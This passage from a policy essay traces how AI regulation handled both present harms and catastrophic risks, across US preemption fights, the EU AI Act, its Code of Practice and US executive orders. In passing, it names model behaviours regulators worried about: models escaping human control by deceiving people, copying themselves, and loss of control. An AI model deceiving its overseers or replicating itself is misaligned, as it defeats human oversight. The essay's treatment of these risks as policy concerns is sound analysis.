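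Blackburn's position was less absolute than theirs. She said Congress could not block state laws "until" it passed preemptive legislation such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). This leaves room for a bargain in which Congress passes a strong law protecting children and gives AI companies relief from state laws on other subjects.

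Curi reported in September 2026 that Megan Garcia refuses "a bad AI law", which rules out that bargain. In June 2025, she had written to lawmakers that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Her position is partly self-interested, because general AI rules can protect children too. The chatbot she blames for her son's death was a general technology before it was a children's product, and a children's law written in 2025 might not cover the next such technology. Parents who think Congress will never offer anything better could reasonably disagree with her.

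### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again within five months. On 17 November 2025, news emerged that House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption*, a report by the Center for American Progress. Congress passes this bill every year, so senators are under pressure to accept individual provisions they dislike. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) reports that attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders on 25 November to object.

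Republicans then took preemption out of the bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a $150 million lobbying contest in which ARI supported state laws and the super PAC Leading the Future opposed them. ARI named protecting children among its top priorities, along with crime and national security.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This revived the Senate's funding condition without a vote in Congress.

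The order also directed officials to draft a federal preemption law, but section 8 barred them from proposing to override state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI. It didn't exempt state rules on discrimination or frontier AI, and the order criticised Colorado's discrimination law by name. The exemptions applied only to the proposed legislation and didn't prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law, so parents again had less protection than the order appeared to offer.

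Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right that an executive order can't repeal a statute, but lawsuits and the loss of money can make a legislature reconsider. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's discrimination law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had amended the law before, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Still, the ethics camp's leading state law became much weaker without any federal statute.

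Federal officials also tried to weaken such laws through the Federal Trade Commission, which in July 2026 asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules "impliedly" preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A coalition that can persuade senators has much less influence over a lawsuit or an agency statement.

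### Federal frontier rules in return for state ones

The 2025 moratorium would have overridden state laws without replacing them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered more in return for preemption. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), puts the governance of frontier AI first. The 269-page text would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits every six months, and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

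This time the safety camp stood to gain, because no state required independent audits of frontier models, and SB 53 had become law partly because it left them out. Unions and consumer advocates had little reason to accept a freeze on state laws in exchange for audits for catastrophic risk, and they objected, as did House Democrats within hours. The offer didn't win over the whole safety camp either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

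Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would restrict the states less. It would bar them from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, apply general laws, and regulate the organisations and people who use AI. The federal government would therefore take over the safety camp's own issues. Because the bar covers only "new" obligations, SB 53 and the RAISE Act may stay in force, but states could no longer strengthen them, for example by making California's voluntary audits compulsory. States could still legislate on most of the ethics camp's issues, but a court that read "developer" broadly might strike down a state law requiring software companies to have their hiring tools audited for bias.

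On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a revised explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. ARI and its allies had asked the Senate for the same arrangement in September. It would largely remove the need to trade one group's protections for another's, provided that someone can decide which of two laws is "more protective". That could be hard to judge if, for instance, a state law required faster incident reports but exempted more companies.

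A federal floor would also deny the industry most of what it wanted from preemption, because companies would still have to follow up to 50 sets of stricter state rules. Trump, whose administration asked for a light national standard, can veto the bill. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats may have to choose between passing a floor that he rejects and negotiating a limit on some kinds of state law.

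### Whether defence is easier

Defensive coalitions seem easier to assemble. The 130 organisations that opposed the moratorium were asking senators to delete a provision, so they didn't have to agree on how to audit a model or what counts as discrimination, and each could defend a different state law. A coalition for a new law has to agree on what the law will require, and members may lose interest if the drafters leave out their demands.

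The victories are weaker evidence that such coalitions hold together. Congress rejects or ignores most proposals, so the side that wants nothing to pass usually wins, whether or not it is united. SB 1047's supporters also stayed together, but they lost because the governor vetoed the bill. A fair comparison would require seeing how members respond to a valuable offer that benefits only them. The 2025 deal was not valuable, because its burden test threatened the laws it was supposed to protect. The episode does show that expert drafting advice can hold a coalition together. Once lawyers had explained the test, children's groups and musicians could see they would be giving up their allies' protections for very little.

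Blackburn's case best shows the risk of relying on unity among organisations. Her allied organisations stayed united, but she accepted a deal for about a day, and Trahan later put her name to a freeze that unions opposed. Legislators can make a trade that no member of the coalition has agreed to. The next offer may also be better drafted. It could, for example, offer a strong federal children's law with no burden test in return for ending state rules on discrimination or frontier models. Garcia has said she would refuse such a trade, but many parents' groups have spent years trying to get a law like that.

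## One law for both kinds of risk: the EU AI Act

The European Union put rules on biased hiring software and rules on frontier models into a single law, which neither Congress nor California's legislature has tried. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies directly in every member state and binds companies elsewhere if their systems' output affects people in the EU. Both agendas depended on the same final vote, so the Act is a good test of how bundling affects each, during and after the negotiations.

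### Duties by use and duties by model

The Act's first track regulates systems according to their use, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes its four levels. Article 5 bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics). Articles 6 to 15 regulate high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit checks, education and policing. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the risks, examine its data for bias, and make sure a person can oversee the program. Article 50 sets transparency rules for less risky systems, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems face few or no requirements under the Act.

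The second track covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT do. Developers must document these models and give information to companies that build products on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, its developer must also test it, reduce those risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that a model belongs to this group if evaluations reveal high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as GPT-4's did. This threshold is a tenth of the main one in California's SB 1047.

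The first track covers most of what the ethics camp works on, and the extra duties on the second resemble the safety camp's demands. But on paper, the developer of a frontier model has to deal with both camps' concerns, because the Act's concept of systemic risk includes both. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions chemical and nuclear risks, models that copy themselves, and "harmful bias and discrimination".

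### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had only the first track, which defined high risk by use. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) explains that a company that trained a language model for no particular purpose would therefore have had almost no duties. A small firm that turned the model into a program for screening CVs would have had to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, even though it couldn't inspect the training data.

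The Council, which represents the member states' governments, began to close this gap when its Slovenian presidency drafted a separate article on general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute was already lobbying on the subject, having started work in Brussels in May 2021 with two employees, Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk. In March 2022 its president, Max Tegmark, told a parliamentary hearing that the law should apply its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards to general-purpose systems, according to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022).

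The institute set out the details two months later in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Developers would have to meet those standards in full and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database, and have an outside body assess the systems before release. The institute argued that a single fault in a general model could affect hundreds of products built on it. Its examples were anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data, and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide, and it did not argue from the risk of extinction. It also warned that small European companies would otherwise bear the cost of making mostly American systems comply.

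In October 2022 the institute and The Future Society, a think tank that also works on risks from advanced AI, joined eight digital rights and civil liberties groups in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*. The eight included Access Now, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups. The ten groups asked Parliament to make developers of general-purpose systems meet all the high-risk requirements, which was stricter than what the institute had asked for in May. Companies deploying the systems would keep the duties they were best placed to carry out, such as human oversight.

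This is one of the clearest joint platforms the two camps have produced, and it predates their public quarrel of 2023. It was also an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that the parties agreed on policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In an online AMA in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk said one of the institute's two European priorities was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". The joint letter mentions only harms that had already happened. The institute had published this motive, so the rights groups could have known about it, but they didn't need to share it.

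The alliance behind the AI Act had a practical basis that the one behind SB 1047 lacked. A company that rents a model can't easily remove a bias or a dangerous capability that the model acquired in training, so making the original developer responsible helps with both problems. SB 1047 offered SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women no comparable remedy for their complaints.

The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. It accepted duties for general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out most of the details. It also exempted developers whose instructions ruled out every high-risk use, unless the developers had good reason to expect misuse.

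### Did the camps coordinate?

Gebru and other ethics researchers attacked that exemption in April 2023. They compared it to privacy notices that nobody reads, and argued that it would pass all liability to the companies least able to find or fix a fault. The researchers came from the AI Now Institute, Gebru's institute DAIR, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere, and Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports 57 other signatories. A few weeks earlier, Gebru had condemned the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which also prompted a group of European legislators to write their own open letter. Yet she and the Future of Life Institute both wanted the law to cover the developers of general models, which was the central question in Brussels.

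The two groups wanted somewhat different laws. Gebru and colleagues feared that excitement about ChatGPT would lead legislators to regulate only chatbots. Their definition would have included image recognition and complicated statistical models that an agency could adapt to allocate welfare benefits. They wanted scrutiny of how developers collect data, including images scraped without consent, and they warned against narrow tests that companies could treat as a formality. The institute's proposed definition was also broad, but by July 2023 it was putting more weight on capability. *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) cited both harms that had already begun and warnings from AI pioneers about the "safety threat from advanced AI systems".

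The institute worked openly with European rights groups. Brakel and Uuk reported that they coordinated with other technology organisations in Brussels and had backed an EDRi statement on bias, discrimination and fairness. In the same session, one of them wrote that work on current and future risks "can go hand in hand". There is no similar evidence that the institute had contact with AI Now or DAIR, whose brief seems to have been a parallel effort.

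The European groups also kept the demand in a platform they wrote without the institute. In Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, 13 organisations asked for clear obligations on providers of general-purpose AI, alongside their demands on high-risk systems. Seven of the 13 had signed the letter of October 2022. Another of the 13, AlgorithmWatch, later published Müller and Spielkamp's version of the distraction argument.

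Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, with duties for developers of "foundation models", the term then used for large models that others build on. Both camps had gained by this point, because the draft law now covered the companies whose data and design choices the ethics camp criticised and addressed safety camp concerns that the original proposal had left out.

### The attempt to leave models to self-regulation

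Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text in meetings known as trilogues. By October 2023 they were discussing a plan with several tiers. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note from the Spanish presidency dated 17 October, describes basic transparency duties for all foundation models. "Very capable" models would also face regular tests by outside experts approved by a new AI Office, and checks by independent auditors. A further tier would cover widely used general-purpose systems, with suggested thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million individuals.

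The tiers based on capability suited concerns about models that are dangerous even if few people use them, such as one that can help design a weapon, while the tiers based on reach suited concerns about systems like a mildly biased chatbot, which does most of its damage because so many people use it.

In November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish a data sheet for each model listing its intended uses and the results of studies on bias, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three governments argued that the danger comes from how people apply AI, not from the underlying technology, TechInformed reports. The California Chamber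 of Commerce made the same argument against SB 1047 a year later.

The proposal would have kept the rules on high-risk uses, which would have preserved most of the ethics camp's agenda but almost none of the safety camp's. If the camps had been only rivals, rights advocates could have accepted it. But they had their own reason to oppose it, since it would have left small companies responsible for faults in models they hadn't built.

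French and German start-ups had pressed their governments for the change. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* names France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister close to President Macron, handled Mistral's lobbying. American companies had been lobbying for longer. According to Transformer, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that two thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on AI in 2023 were with industry.

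The Future of Life Institute responded with a campaign called *Save the EU AI Act*. The institute again talked more about small businesses and corporate profits than about catastrophe, and cited support from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small firms. A group of AI experts also warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would make it a historic failure.

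Despite the three governments' objections, the deal of 8 December 2023 included binding duties and a stricter tier for models with systemic risk. But it dropped parts of the October plan. The Act requires developers to test the most capable models, but doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. The deal also dropped the tier for widely used systems, although the Commission may consider a model's reach when deciding whether to place it in the stricter tier.

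Industry and its critics disagreed about who had won. The business group DigitalEurope complained that "the last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned the idea of regulating uses (Cyprus Mail, *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*, 2023). Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) thought the developers of the most advanced systems had "scored a major victory". Each compared the deal with a different alternative. The safety camp had gained more than anyone relative to the 2021 proposal, but it had lost the compulsory outside testing in October's plan. The ethics camp had lost that plan's tier that best fitted harms caused by scale.

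### What rights groups lost on policing

The same deal disappointed rights groups on biometric surveillance. Parliament had voted in June to ban real-time biometric identification (mostly live facial recognition) in public places without exceptions, but the final text lets police use it in several situations. In *EU AI Act* (2023), Ella Jakubowska of EDRi said it was hard to be excited about a law that had for the first time "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc".

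Two facts suggest that Parliament may have made concessions on policing in exchange for the model rules. First, *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reported on 7 December that negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models but were still stuck on police practices. Parliament gave way on policing a day later. Second, France had opposed Parliament on both subjects. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, based on more than 100 documents from ambassadors' meetings, found that France had led the push for police and border exemptions. A government that backs down on one subject often expects something in return on the other.

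The October note is strong evidence against this explanation. A month before the three governments' paper became public, the Spanish presidency had outlined compromises on policing that closely resemble the final deal.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency's compromise, October 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public | Complete ban | Ban with exceptions for certain victims, imminent threats and suspects in 16 serious crimes | Ban with exceptions for certain victims, terrorist attacks and suspects in listed serious crimes |
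| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | One option was a ban only in workplaces and education | Ban only in workplaces and education |
| Predicting who will offend | Ban, for individuals and groups | Narrow ban on acting solely on an AI prediction | Partial ban, for example on predictions from personality traits |
| Collecting facial images from the internet in bulk for recognition databases | Ban | Governments open to a ban | Ban |

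The presidency described a "package" that exchanged some rules on surveillance for others. Parliament would give up some of its bans, and in return the law would treat those practices as high-risk and might add safeguards. The note discusses foundation models separately and doesn't make either subject conditional on the other.

Rights groups would therefore probably have lost most of these bans even if nobody in Brussels had worried about advanced AI, because interior ministries wanted the tools for their own reasons. The safety camp may still have had some effect through the timetable. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) reports that the model rules and facial recognition had both stalled the talks for a month, so saving the model rules left less time for facial recognition. That would support the distraction argument, but the concessions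 in the table were on offer before the competition for time became acute.

The table omits some of the losses. Agence Europe reported that police may use a high-risk tool in an emergency before it has passed its conformity assessment. EDRi objected that developers had wide discretion to declare their own systems not high-risk, and that police, migration and national security authorities had received various exemptions. One of Parliament's own negotiators, the liberal Svenja Hahn, was still attacking the compromise on biometrics in January 2024, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024).

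Even without a trade between the camps, bundling meant that members of Parliament who disliked the exceptions for facial recognition could reject them only by rejecting the whole Act, including its rules on hiring, credit and frontier models. The ethics camp got a far broader law on present harms than any American state has passed, but with gaps in its coverage of government uses of AI.

### The Code of Practice ranks the risks

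The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify in detail how. A voluntary Code of Practice provides that detail, and companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission's AI Office. Yoshua Bengio, a signatory of the extinction statement, chaired one of their working groups. Their successive drafts ranked the risks, which the Act had not done.

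| Version | Risks that developers always had to assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A main list, with a new list of additional risks to consider | Compulsory, but many other risks to fundamental rights optional |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
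| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Not on the list of four, but among the risks to fundamental rights that developers must consider when looking for others |

The third draft caused the main dispute. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* points out that discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to the optional one. Privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images were optional too. Developers had to select an optional risk for assessment only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the model.

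*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT Europe, explains why this made a large practical difference. For each risk it selected, a developer had to define levels of severity, including an unacceptable level. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had identified. If a company decided that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk of its model, it would set no limit on discrimination, and no assessor would have to question the omission.

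The drafters had two main reasons. They believed other rules dealt better with these harms, including the Act's own rules on high-risk systems, data protection law, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. They also read the Act as covering only risks arising from the special capabilities of the most advanced models. On this reading, discrimination doesn't qualify, because a small, old model can discriminate too.

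CDT answered the first point by showing how the laws could leave some harms uncovered. A chatbot that gives worse career advice to speakers of a minority dialect may not be a high-risk system, so nobody would have to assess it for bias. A company that builds a hiring tool on the same model does have duties, but only for risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design, and it can't retrain the model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The 2022 joint letter had also argued that some faults can be fixed only in the original model.

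On the second point, CDT cited research on prejudice against African-American English, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a good counterexample because at least one kind of discrimination can get worse as models become more capable, though it doesn't show that most kinds do.

Eight of the Act's negotiators went further and accused the code's drafters of rewriting the Act. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues told the responsible Commission vice-president that voluntary assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy "was never the intention". They included conservatives, socialists, liberals and Greens from Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council. In their view, a model's capabilities determine whether the rules cover it,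 but the developer of any covered model must assess every kind of systemic risk. They thought the drafters had confused these two steps.

Their account of the structure is plausible, and recital 110 supports it by naming discrimination. But they quoted only part of the definition. Article 3(65) begins by describing systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, the phrase the drafters relied on. The negotiators had agreed on a sentence that covered both agendas without settling how the two fitted together, so the dispute returned as soon as someone had to turn that sentence into a list. Stix and Maas had warned of this brittleness in 2021.

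### Whether the safety camp caused the downgrade

Three of the four compulsory risks are the safety camp's central concerns, and the fourth, manipulation, worries both camps. Safety advocates do not seem to have pushed the ethics camp's subjects off the list, because The Future Society and Pour Demain, a think tank that also works on advanced AI, signed *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) with the children's group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe. They called it dangerous to treat risks to fundamental rights and children as optional. The Future of Life Institute, which had signed the joint letter in 2022, did not sign this one, though that doesn't show what it thought.

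The companies' influence is a better explanation. According to the letter, the change had been defended as a way to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a framework that many companies already had. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, found that large technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting from early on. Meta's chief lobbyist had also said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and such threats gave companies leverage because signing was voluntary.

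The safety camp had an indirect effect. Many developers had already published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as models helping people make biological weapons, partly because safety researchers had spent years asking for them. Almost none of those frameworks dealt seriously with human rights or child abuse material, as the signatories pointed out. A drafter looking for a list of risks that companies would accept therefore found one that matched the safety camp's priorities. The ethics camp had no equivalent set of voluntary commitments for model developers, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

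The final Code of 10 July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks. It also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which is firmer than the third draft's optional list. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations, told IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while developers had "obtained important concessions" (*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). The safety camp clearly did better at this stage, because a developer can't leave out cyberattacks as irrelevant to its model but can still consider discrimination and conclude that it isn't a systemic risk.

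Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. Around the turn of the year, users of its chatbot Grok used it to make sexual images of real people, including children, on a large scale. Nine months earlier, civil society groups had wanted intimate images and child abuse material, among other risks, on the compulsory list. If these had been listed, xAI would have had to set a limit in advance and explain how it would keep to it, though this might not have prevented the scandal, since a company can assess a risk badly.

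### The Digital Omnibus

By then the Commission was trying to loosen the Act. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, amendments meant to simplify EU digital rules. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Its main change was to delay the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply six days later, from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the affected uses. High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A job applicant whom a biased program rejects in 2026 must therefore wait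 16 months longer for the protections at the core of the original proposal.

The delay left the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, "untouched", according to TNW's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The AI Office gained exclusive responsibility for supervising systems built on a model from the same company, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that national authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement, border control and finance.

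The high-risk rules were delayed partly for administrative reasons. CMS blames late technical standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities. The high-risk rules reach thousands of companies through 27 national systems, whereas the strictest model rules involve a handful of developers and one office in Brussels, which already had a Code to work with. Legislators could have kept the deadline and helped companies meet it. They more likely chose to delay because of the cost to business than because they ranked the safety camp's concern with catastrophe above discrimination.

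The Act's structure made that choice easy. Each track had needed the other's supporters in 2023, but once both were law, legislators could amend one without reopening the other. Sharing an Act with the model rules therefore did not protect the rules on hiring and credit.

The Omnibus partly helped the ethics camp. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An auditor can't easily tell whether a program treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group, so the change makes bias testing easier, but it also means more companies will handle very sensitive data.

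The clearest gain was a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission intended its reform to lighten the rules, but Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to the Grok scandal. Legislators who wanted the ban quickly had a reason to support the bill, which also contained the delay. As in the earlier model of a package vote, the ban could have made weakening the rules more attractive to people who cared about present harms, although the published accounts don't show that it changed anyone's vote.

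The ban is also where the two tracks come closest. Like the first track, it prohibits a use. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that it covers not just apps built to undress people in photographs but also providers of general-purpose generative AI that fail to put reasonable safeguards in place. The harm that the Code left off its compulsory list now has a stronger rule than any of the four risks on it, because the Code requires developers to manage those risks, while the ban can take a product off the market.

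The Omnibus set 2 December 2026 as the ban's starting date. The ban's strength will depend on its exception for safeguards, which TNW describes as a carve-out for general-purpose models that already filter such images. Without the exception, a developer could break the law because one determined user got around a good filter. But the exception also means regulators have to decide how many times a filter can fail before it stops counting as effective, and xAI could have argued that Grok had safeguards too.

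## Executive orders and government safety institutes: keeping one agenda and dropping the other

President Biden covered both camps' concerns in an executive order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. An American president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas the European Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to delay the AI Act's rules on hiring and credit.

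### What Biden's order joined together

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), had eight guiding principles, including security, support for workers, civil rights and consumer protection. Section 4 covered the safety camp's subjects, powerful general models that could make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, automate serious cyberattacks, or escape human control by deceiving people. Developers had to report their test results to the government, including whether a model could help someone obtain a biological weapon or might copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure SB 1047 later used. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

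Other sections of the order dealt with present harms. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination by hiring software, and the housing department had to publish guidance on discrimination by tenant-screening software. The Attorney General had to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The health department had to set up a program to track clinical errors caused by AI, including those involving bias. Employers who used AI to monitor their staff would get a reminder that they still had to pay for all hours worked.

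The order's safety and civil rights sections differed in legal force. The law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* explains that the order was mainly addressed to federal agencies but required companies to report on their most capable models. Biden based that duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The civil rights sections mostly told agencies to explain or enforce existing laws, and only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. The safety camp therefore got a new duty on companies, while the ethics camp got guidance that covered more subjects but created less new law.

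Even the reporting requirement was not yet final. A week before Trump won the 2024 election, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) described quarterly reporting as a rule the Commerce Department had proposed the previous month.

### Bletchley and the word "existential"

On the day Biden signed his order, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published a letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who was about to host the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the summit was meant to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI". The signatories, listed by Cantwell-Corn (2023) in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute, the AFL-CIO and Britain's Trades Union Congress.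 They called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks, and said people were already being fired by algorithm or unfairly profiled for loans.

The letter concerned the summit's guest list as well as its agenda. Its signatories wanted the communities most exposed to AI to take part as equals. According to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, Sunak's representative, Matt Clifford, had said the small venue limited the summit to 100 people, but that doesn't explain how the guests were chosen. The exclusion wasn't complete. AI Now attended despite signing the letter, and the declaration that governments agreed at Bletchley mentioned bias and privacy before turning to frontier models.

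The signatories argued that dealing with present harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for general powers, such as inspecting a company's records, but less so for technical skills, since a bias audit doesn't test for dangerous capabilities.

Harris (2023) made the same complaint in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech given in London on 1 November, the summit's first day. She accepted that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity, but asked whether other harms were not also existential for the people affected, such as a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, or the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

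Harris's argument depends on using "existential" in two senses. A wrongful conviction can destroy a person's life, which is reason enough for a government to prevent it, but it doesn't threaten the species. The argument also doesn't help an agency with a limited budget decide what to do first. Its strength was political, because it let Harris apply the word "safety" to both camps' concerns without asking either camp to give up its priorities.

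In the same speech she announced the US AI Safety Institute and a $200 million commitment from ten foundations for aims such as protecting workers and preventing discrimination. The institute's work was narrower than her definition of safety. A year later, the White House's main examples of testing were the institute's agreements with two developers to examine new models before release and the Energy Department's checks for nuclear risks. Other agencies did most of the work on discrimination, and a new president could end that work without changing the institute.

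### Whether the equity provisions sank the rest

Republicans attacked the order on two grounds in their 2024 party platform, claiming that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. A Republican-led House subcommittee focused on the first complaint at a March 2024 hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", where critics objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and described earlier policies as barriers to innovation.

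Leaving equity out of Biden's order might not have saved the reporting duties. Unlike a governor deciding on a bill, Trump could have revoked the civil rights sections and kept section 4, but he revoked everything. The reporting duties were also what critics meant by overreach, because they were the part that bound companies. Some safety advocates might still conclude that bundling the two agendas was the mistake, and the platform's language gives this some support.

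A better test came in 2026, when the administration returned to frontier models and no equity provisions were involved. On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets developers ask the government to assess a model's cyber capabilities, giving it up to 30 days of access before release. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that developers don't have to submit anything. The order also states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or preclearance, and it presents "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed as an achievement. An earlier version had allowed 90 days for the review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quotes Politico's description of the cut as a victory for the industry.

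Biden had required only reports, not licences, and Trump did not restore the reporting requirement. This suggests that the requirement would have been at serious risk even without the equity provisions. Those provisions may still have made the order a more attractive target, but nothing in the later record shows that removing them would have saved the reporting requirement.

### What survived in Washington

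| Biden's programme | Under Trump |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on the most capable models | Revoked; voluntary assessment since June 2026 |
| Testing by the US AI Safety Institute | Continues under a new name, with a focus on security |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Still a goal in the 2025 AI Action Plan |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Rewritten without the equity language; testing and human oversight remain for high-impact uses |
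| Guidance on discrimination by AI | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Labor Department withdrew theirs |

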